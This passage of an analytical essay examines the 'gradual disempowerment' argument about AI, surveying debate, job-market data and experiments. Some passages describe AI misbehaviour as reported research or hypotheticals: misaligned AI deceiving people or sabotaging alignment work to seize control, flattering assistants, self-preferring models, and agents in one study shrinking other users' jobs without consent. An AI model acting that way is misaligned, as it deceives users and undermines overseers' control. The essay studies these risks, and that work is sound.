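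A commenter on Davidson's notes used the French court to make the opposite case. Louis XVI's courtiers read Voltaire, whose ideas helped undermine them, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI would make wit like his plentiful. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the AI systems that write, their work might be about as entertaining as everyone else's, and most people would probably prefer it. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever produces the most content must win. But it assumes that readers can find that 1%, and a recommendation system may decide what they see.

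### Who needs citizens?

States need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This gives governments a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and it lets people threaten to stop cooperating if they are ignored. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds, and the Russian monarchy fell within days. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both the reason and the threat. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would lose little if its citizens stopped working, and if machines replaced its soldiers, it would not risk a mutiny by troops who sympathised with a crowd. AI could also help the state watch and persuade its population.

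Davidson agrees that most citizens could lose influence in this way, but he doesn't see how the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the biggest AI companies could. For that to happen, these few dozen people would have to compete so fiercely that they all lost control, even though truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate.

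Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large organisations work, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than it serves them. If a government's AI is loyal to the state, human officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the republic has turned into a dictatorship. His example is again the British monarchy, which kept its formal power but lost its real power.

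Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If that history is a guide, rulers will fight when they see they are losing power, and AI would have to defeat them openly. The monarchy probably fits Kulveit's argument better after 1688, when monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers without a war.

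One of Kulveit's co-authors offered a simpler explanation of how leaders might fail. A leader could knowingly accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and power and leaves everything to AI afterwards. Leaders who refused would fall behind those who accepted, and even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the gains. These are familiar reasons why treaties fail, but a treaty on AI would not necessarily fail because of them.

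### How one loss can lead to another

Each of these losses might be manageable if the other systems kept working well. For example, voters could tax AI companies to replace lost wages. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and use the resulting policies to earn more. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the process is so hard to resist because the same companies put pressure on the state and the culture that people would use to defend their economic position.

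How far such a process goes depends on the strength of the feedback:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − g)

Here g is the further loss that each point of lost influence causes through the other systems. Suppose people first lose 10 points of economic influence and g is 0.5. The next losses are 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, and the total is 20. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. g can also be negative. If people respond to each loss by winning back half of it, g is −0.5 and the total is 6.7 points.

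Nobody has measured g, and the two sides disagree about whether it is even positive. Davidson asked why the three systems, which start in a good state, would not reinforce one another in the good direction. For example, people with money can defend their political rights and use those rights to protect their money. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that replacing human work weakens all three systems at once, so none of them can be relied on to repair the others.

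In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics tend to shift the problem between the economy, culture and the state. Economists expect the state to redistribute income. When he explains why it might not, they point to democratic culture, and when he explains how culture might change, they return to the economy or the state. He says specialists in one of these systems are especially likely to do this. The criticism is fair when someone relies on another system without asking whether it would still work. It doesn't refute a critic like Davidson, who discussed all three and found each more robust than Kulveit does.

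### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

An AI system is aligned if it does what the people it serves want, and misaligned if it pursues something else. In notes he describes as very rough, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. He sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at those two dangers rather than as a third one. He thinks some scenarios in which all humans lose power to aligned AI seem coherent, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

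Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit says his argument holds if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. It fails if the word means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, but no company is building that. An AI that helps each of the ten firms dismiss its staff is aligned with the firm. Duvenaud likewise told 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed the group operating it.

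Davidson replied that even with Kulveit's weaker definition, he would worry much more about AI that seeks power. He also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were roughly on people's side, millions of copies could spend years improving its alignment. If it were not, the copies might sabotage that work, and the danger would then be the older concern that AI will deceive people to gain control.

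Davidson nevertheless built the best case he could for the other side. In his scenario, about twenty companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Many people prefer assistants that flatter them, so the companies stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings. Users adopt beliefs that justify handing more and more over to AI, and dismiss the remaining critics as hostile. Governments would like to slow down together, but neither side will let the other inspect its AI closely enough to verify a promise. Davidson found this "more convincing than I expected", but still not very likely, because the people who run the companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful AI for themselves.

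One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested a possibility between the two positions. Researchers may find an alignment method that makes AI slower or less capable, and competition may keep most companies from using it. The world would then have misaligned AI even though somebody had solved the technical problem. So it matters how much the method raises costs or weakens the AI. A government could easily require a method that adds 1% to costs, but it would struggle to impose one that halved what its army's AI could do.

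Davidson's last objection is to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a wiser, aligned AI decide could itself be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this by arguing that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. But handing over a decision is still much less dangerous if people can tell when it is going badly and take it back, which is the condition from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

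### Would people let it happen?

The scenario so far contains little organised opposition. Jedlička considers this its main weakness in *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, saying that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In the formula, they assume that g is positive.

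People have often fought technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy tightly, and the United States leaves more to companies. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

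These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more success because studios still needed their scripts. A strike loses its force once an employer can do without the strikers, so workers would have to act while they were still needed, possibly before most of them felt any loss. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

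His own idea of a "social singularity" partly answers the problem of timing. The expectation of very powerful AI may change society before the AI exists, and if enough people believe a warning, they may prevent what it predicts. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience, and the technology site Futurism took up the story a day later. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, quoted Jay Chooi, the head of a company that evaluates robots in workplaces, who put gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list". Chooi added that many people feel powerless because solving it would take a society-wide effort. That feeling could weaken the resistance that Jedlička expects.

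### Is there time to wait?

Critics who accept much of the argument may still think other problems are more urgent. Davidson notes that a sudden takeover or coup leaves no time to respond, while a gradual process lets people watch the damage, understand it better and use more capable AI to repair it. This reasoning makes sense for losses people can reverse, but relying on it is riskier for skills and institutions that disappear through lack of use, because nobody may be left to restore them.

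Kulveit's essay questions the idea that future AI will solve the problem on people's behalf. It argues that powerful companies and governments, rather than ordinary people, will build that AI and decide whom it serves. By then, these institutions will already have replaced many of their own staff with weaker AI and changed what they reward.

Kulveit also believes that many clever people "flinch" from the argument and turn to a more familiar danger. He suspects incentives play a part, since people in AI laboratories and safety research have built their careers around technical risks. Several readers gave explanations less flattering to the argument. One had found the summary unlikely and stopped reading, and another wanted a detailed story of how a particular country would change over five years. The second reader's request is reasonable, because a mechanism that could operate in any country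 is difficult to test until someone specifies what it would do in one. Kulveit ended the essay by admitting that he didn't know what was really going on.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work:

- Measuring the loss. Researchers could track how much of the economy AI accounts for, how much of culture it produces and how many important decisions it makes.
- Limiting AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI's ownership of property. Taxes on AI revenue could support people and pay for human participation.
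- Strengthening human influence. This includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI whose outputs people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests.
- Studying how to keep a whole society aligned with people, since research on single AI systems doesn't answer that question.

Some of these measures would face the same pressures they are meant to resist. A tax on AI needs a legislature that AI companies have not captured, and a country that limits AI when others do not may lose business or military strength to them. An AI delegate could help a busy citizen keep up with politics, but it would probably come from one of the companies the citizen wants regulated.

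In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how much procedural safeguards would help when governments keep reacting to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. In his simulation, the human ability to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. He chose the simulation's equations, so these numbers reflect his assumptions and are not a forecast. He proposes stronger measures, such as constitutionally protected budgets for preventing long-term problems. Another would require people to deliberate on the most important decisions even when AI would be quicker, because people lose the ability to govern if they never practise it.

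Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that all the known options seem horrible to him. The most effective ones would require governments to control AI far more closely than they do now, which would make those governments hard for citizens to restrain.

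## Present-day choices between people and AI

Employers, AI systems and private individuals already make many separate choices that favour AI over people. Economists have studied employers' choices most closely. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The gap has since grown, but economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

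### Fewer first jobs

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month, puts software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed group, and home health aides near the other end.

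From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 young workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025. The 16% in the earlier version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms.

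Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the lab's sample grew by about 6%. The missing jobs also amount to just under 1% of all jobs in the sample. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, and about 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall is 21 jobs for every 100 that young workers in those two groups held at that time.

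Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Since 2022, the chance that young workers will leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Base pay followed similar trends in both. Reduced hiring is easy to overlook because people who would have applied for a job seldom learn why nobody advertised it. An employer who chooses AI because it costs less may also send the "why pay more?" message that Jayaram found in prenatal selection, but payroll records can't show how young people interpret it.

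The change in young people's employment also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, publishes data on whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, and was flat or rising where they tend to work with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through practice. If so, employers who stop hiring beginners also reduce the number of people who will later have the experience that AI can't yet replace.

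Women are more exposed to AI than men because of the jobs they do. In the lab's figures, 43.8% of women work in the most exposed group of jobs, compared with 32.4% of men. But young women's employment has done worse than young men's in all five groups, so exposure does not explain the whole difference.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern and do not claim to have shown its cause. Part of the fall reverses an earlier boom. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The fall erased the pandemic gain and then continued for more than three years, leaving relative employment about 17 points below its level before the boom.

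Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. But exposed jobs often require a degree, and no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. With a slightly different set of firms, it shrank to 6, which could easily be chance.

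The smaller figures may be closer to AI's real effect if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

Remote work is another possible cause, since firms may find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI and fewer jobs was much weaker after accounting for remote work. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the results disagree because the two data sets differ.

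The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In that sample, young people in the most exposed group fell 13 points behind those in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. A large national survey showed a difference of only about 2 points, small enough to be chance. The economists' summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Even so, the gap for the whole country is probably smaller than 19%.

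AI seems to have had little effect at first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. AI has probably contributed since then, though how much is still unknown. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it is largest where people hand tasks over to AI.

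### Unemployed graduates and growing firms

If AI were keeping people from entering the workforce, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using a monthly national survey. They looked at June, July and August 2026 because graduates enter the job market in those months, and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year.

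The rate did not jump in 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who trains as a programmer and ends up working in a shop is missing from the count of young programmers but is not unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the survey's figures very noisy for small groups of young workers, so the survey could miss a modest rise.

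A study of individual firms seems to show the opposite. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, linked staffing data for more than 21,000 American firms to their spending records from Ramp, the financial software company where he works. Firms that invested heavily in AI employed 10% more people two years later, and 12% more in entry-level jobs. Firms that spent only a little on AI saw no significant change.

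Kharazian notes that the firms adopting AI were already larger and growing faster than the others, so rapid growth could explain both their AI spending and their hiring. A firm may also grow by taking customers from a rival that then cuts jobs. Still, the study shows that heavy AI use and more entry-level hiring can occur together, at least in firms that are doing well.

The newest national figures are also hard to interpret. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, while the number of payroll jobs was almost unchanged over the month (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by a million people in a year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the same period, so the number of people with jobs hardly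 changed.

The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, which does not fit the idea that AI caused the latest drop by making people give up looking for work. AI also creates some jobs, and investment in it helped manufacturing add 13,000 that month. National totals are in any case a poor way to detect a change that affects less than 1% of jobs.

### When AI does the choosing

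AI systems now make some choices themselves, such as which product to recommend or how to sort job applications. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such systems favour text written by AI. Jan Kulveit, a co-author, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers adapted a method from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive equivalent applications from people of different groups.

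The researchers gave language models two descriptions of the same kind of item, one written by a person and the other by a model, and asked them to choose. The items were consumer products, scientific papers and films. The researchers swapped the order of the descriptions because models often favour whichever option comes first. Thirteen human research assistants made similar choices for comparison. The figures below are for descriptions written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023.

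| Item | GPT-4 chose the AI-written text | People chose the AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The human comparison matters because the models may have preferred AI-written text for its quality. For products, most people preferred the human version, so quality doesn't explain the models' preference unless people are poor judges of advertisements. For papers and films, people also leaned towards the AI's text, so quality may explain much of the models' preference. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison. GPT-4 may also have favoured a familiar style without recognising that an AI had written the text, but human writers would be at a disadvantage either way.

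*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar bias in job applications. Models tended to choose CVs they had written themselves over CVs written by people, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple measures that made it harder for a model to recognise its own text, or discouraged it from using that recognition, cut the bias by more than half.

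This result gives each applicant a reason to let AI write the application, and people who don't will do worse as others switch. But the model favours AI-written text, not AI workers, and the successful applicant is still a person.

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Laurito and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models of that period. There is some evidence of the same tendency in recent models. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", which tested current models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that they preferred their own output even when human work was better. This finding addresses the objection about quality more directly, but it concerns models judging their own work, and the test did not repeat the choice between products, papers and films. The size of the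 general bias in current models therefore remains uncertain.

### Letting a chatbot decide

People also let AI make judgements for them in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

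Their definition of disempowerment concerns a person's own life rather than influence on society. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered.

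A single conversation rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three patterns:

- The AI could distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief that relatives and the government are spying on them.
- The user lets the AI make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is "toxic" or "abusive".
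- The user lets the AI take personal decisions or actions, such as writing every message to a romantic interest.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three patterns, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

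In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's words and often regretted it. A typical comment about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following such advice never return to the conversation to say so.

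The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users showed regret about an action, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, which suggests that they had not noticed the problem. A company that trained its assistant to maximise these ratings could make the problem worse.

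That conclusion has limits. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Companies also often train with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, rather than directly on thumbs up. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, at least on these prompts.

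The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

The exact rates are also uncertain because another Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could rate a case mild or severe when a person rated it moderate and still meet that standard. The results also come from one company's chatbot, and about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since released newer models, and current assistants may do better or worse.

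### One agent for each person

Many people may soon have an AI agent that acts for them, such as by booking appointments or ordering food. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when these agents have to share something. It compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user. The study ran 77 scenarios with up to five recent models.

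In one set of scenarios, agents acting for researchers shared a limited computing budget. In another, agents acting for programmers competed to have code accepted before a deadline. In a third, agents acting for patients tried to get urgent appointments at a full clinic. The table shows the average results for two Claude models when the separate agents could communicate. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible result, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who were seen in time without another patient losing out.

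| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

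Some agents serving different people got in one another's way. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, although the group usually scored higher when this happened. Other failures had little to do with competing interests. In larger teams, many agents never acted at all. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the special request nearly always reached the agent that made the final booking, but often only after that agent had confirmed the order.

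Better rules solved much of the problem. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate then rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. For group bookings, blocking agents from confirming until they had read their messages helped. Separate agents can therefore avoid a bad result, but somebody has to set the rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems that arise on their own may have no one to do this.

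Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When warned that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took the same road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents based on two other model families shifted the same way but did not all end up on one road.

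Here the choices were separate but had a common cause, because every agent ran on the same model and read the same warning. People benefited from the agents' mistake. In groups of 15 agents and five humans, the agents' journeys took 80 minutes on average and the humans' took 44. If the agents had been driving for customers, the customers would have had longer journeys because they let the agents choose.

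A small difference between agents can help a group complete more jobs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete at most eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed six on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. A Gemini model also did best with different numbers, while Haiku, a Claude model, made the same choice every time.

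### Why these figures do not measure standing

The gradual disempowerment argument holds that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. If so, losing jobs can lower people's standing. But either can fall without the other. A young programmer without a job can still vote for a party that promises to tax AI companies. A government department could also keep all its staff while they do little more than approve an AI's decisions, a change that payroll figures would not show.

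The experiments on AI-written text measure which product or applicant is chosen, and there are usually people on both sides of the choice. Conversations with Claude show how some users give up their own judgement, but not whether politicians or employers then take those users less seriously. Paliskara and colleagues measured how well agents completed their users' tasks, and a single coordinator could score better on that measure while leaving each user with less control.

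To detect a loss of standing, researchers would have to track how institutions treat people after coming to need them less. For example, they could compare regions where AI has replaced many workers with similar regions where it has not, and see whether governments or employers later spend less on schools, training or health care. Such a study would be difficult now, because the shortfall in young people's jobs is less than 1% of employment in the payroll sample, so few institutions have a reason to treat people differently.

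## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

No published work appears to compare prenatal selection directly with humans losing standing to AI. The comparison draws on two bodies of writing that seldom refer to each other, one about disability and reproduction and the other about the long-term risks of AI.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) compares humanity under very capable AI to a person under conservatorship, an American legal arrangement in which a judge gives a guardian control over someone's life. Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule for 13 years. A guardian may act in a person's interest and still leave her without a say, and Krook expects the same of AI that serves people well. But a conservatorship begins with one court order and has a named guardian, so the comparison can't explain how separate individual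 choices might lead to the same position.

Rua Williams, a computing scholar at Purdue University, connects AI with eugenics in *Disabling Intelligences*. Williams uses the word "metaeugenics" for absorbed beliefs that drive eugenic behaviour in private life, relationships and politics. Such beliefs would be a common cause of separate choices, much like the bias Kaposy sees behind decisions about Down syndrome. However, Williams is mainly concerned with how AI affects disabled people now, not with whether humans in general could lose influence.

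### The six questions applied to every case

The answers for AI are partly predictions, since most of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe has not happened.

| Question | Down syndrome screening | Embryo selection | Sex selection in South Korea | Cochlear implants and signing | AI replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses, and who loses? | Parents choose; people with Down syndrome may lose | Parents choose; families who abstain and patients with rarer conditions may lose | Parents chose, often under family pressure; women lost, and later men seeking wives | Mostly hearing parents choose; signing Deaf people lose | Employers, officials and users choose; workers lose first, perhaps everyone later |
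| Who set the options? | Health authorities | Companies, with little regulation | Government and doctors | Doctors, health services and schools | A few developers and governments |
| Is the group renewed from outside? | Yes, by chance | Mostly, by chance | Yes, about half of all conceptions | Deaf children are born, but only signers can pass on the language | People are born, but lost skills and institutions may not return |
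| Self-correcting or self-reinforcing? | No clear sign of either | Self-reinforcing if families compete | Reversed when parents' needs changed | Self-reinforcing | Self-reinforcing, unless people resist |
| Do living members keep their power? | They had little, but have gained rights and services | So far | Yes | They have little, and few people to use it | Uncertain |
| Who could reverse it? | Parents and health authorities | Parents and regulators | Parents, who did | Schools and health services, while signers remain | Governments and developers, while people can still influence them |

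Down syndrome screening, the most debated case, matches AI poorly on renewal and self-reinforcement. Signing Deaf communities match it better on both. Embryo selection is most like the competition between firms, because parents who abstain may put their own child at a disadvantage. South Korea is the only case where a large loss reversed, and women there had far more power than disabled people or signing Deaf people have had.

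### The case for the model

Still, the screening case shows that a large social change can come from choices that are each easy to defend. A woman deciding about a pregnancy and a hospital manager choosing a diagnostic program may both have good reasons, and neither would decide better by considering how many people nationwide make the same choice.

Those reasons can turn into expectations. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and notes that some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that putting a human surgeon in charge might one day look like letting a child operate on a "Take Your Kid to Work Day". Prenatal testing has also started to become an expectation for some women. Máire Lea-Wilson felt that hospital staff blamed her for declining it.

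Cost matters in both cases, though not equally. The Danish committee of 1977 weighed the price of testing against the price of care, but parents decide for many other reasons. Cost therefore explains a country's choice of tests better than it explains what parents do with the results. A firm, by contrast, can compare costs to decide both whether to develop an AI system and whether to replace staff with it.

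Many separate choices may also add up to a result nobody intended. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy of automated companies that displaces most people and eventually endangers them through its waste and use of resources, although "no single human decision-making entity would be responsible". Denmark likewise did not plan to halve Down syndrome births in 2004, even if officials could foresee a steep fall.

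A single refusal does little to change the overall trend in either case, but it is weaker against AI than against screening. A woman who continues a pregnancy after screening hardly affects the national figures, but her child is born. A firm that keeps its staff instead of replacing them with AI may lose its customers to a cheaper rival and have to dismiss the staff anyway.

### Choosers inside and outside the group

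Parents who screen for Down syndrome can't acquire it, so they never risk joining the group whose births their decisions reduce. But AI may eventually replace the employers and officials who adopt it, too. This should make people more cautious about AI than parents have reason to be about screening.

But self-interest may not be enough to protect people. The Ithaca commuters lost their own railway, and all ten firms in the example ended up poorer. Belonging to a group protects people only if they can see the combined result of their choices and agree to avoid it.

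"Humans" is also too broad a term for the people who choose. The executive who stops hiring beginners is not one of the graduates looking for a first job, and she may gain from the change for a long time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. Early losses to AI are therefore more like the case of parents and disabled people than the word "humans" suggests, because one group makes the choices and another loses by them. By the time the executive herself is at risk, the graduates may have lost the jobs and influence that would have made them useful allies.

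When AI systems make the choices, the choosers are again outside the affected group, as parents are in prenatal selection. Evidence that AI systems favour AI over humans is so far limited to narrow tasks, such as preferring text written by AI. People could also lose control without AI gaining any, for instance if automated systems become so entangled that nobody can steer them. This has no equivalent in prenatal selection, where parents get the outcome they chose.

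### The unborn and the living

The largest moral difference is that screening changes who is born, while disempowerment takes something from people who already exist. A critic who says screening harms the people who are never born has to explain how someone who never lives can be a victim. But a clerk who loses her income or a citizen whose vote stops mattering is worse off than before. Someone who sees nothing wrong with prenatal selection can therefore object to disempowerment without contradiction.

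Living people can also agree to give something up. According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, but Krook holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. That seems too strong for small decisions, since a passenger who lets a car drive itself has lost little if she can take the wheel again. Krook's view is more plausible for a whole society that can't reclaim what it gave up.

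The difference may narrow over time. Children born after people had handed most decisions to AI would never have had the influence their grandparents lost. Births could also become a political question. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that a state paying everyone a basic income would probably have to restrict reproduction, because each child would cost taxpayers money and never add to production. Duvenaud agreed that unlimited growth would be unstable. Such a state would have a direct financial interest in who is born, as the Danish committee did in 1977.

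### What returns and what does not

If every country stopped prenatal testing today, births of children with Down syndrome would return to their expected level within about a year. Human talent also returns with each generation, since babies born in 2050 will be as able to learn as babies born now. But they will need people to teach them and institutions where they can use what they learn.

Losing a skill is therefore more like losing Auslan than like a fall in Down syndrome births. Krook predicts widespread "de-skilling" and cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and did not show that people had lost any ability, so it only weakly supports his prediction.

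Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the danger goes beyond forgotten knowledge. He describes caring as a set of skills that people develop through practice and that involve them in the world and with one another. If he is right, handing over care to AI could weaken people's concern for those who depend on them. A society would then lose one of its reasons to support people who can't earn a living, just as their number grew.

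Some skills should be easier to recover than a language community, because books and films can preserve a craft and AI could teach it. Recovering influence is harder, because whoever now holds it has to give it back. Parents can raise the number of Down syndrome births without anyone's permission, but citizens can't restore parliament's power if the organisations that now make the decisions refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore looks at whether people still have real decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

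### Numbers are a poor guide to standing

In Denmark and South Korea, life improved in important ways for living members of the affected groups while selection reduced those groups' births. Conversely, the human population could stay at eight billion while human influence collapsed. The cases therefore do not support inferring a group's loss of standing from its disappearance.

Institutions extended rights and services to people with Down syndrome, whose work they hardly needed. This also counts against a simple version of the AI argument, in which people lose standing once their work isn't needed. But the institutions still needed the work of these people's relatives, so we can't infer from this case what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

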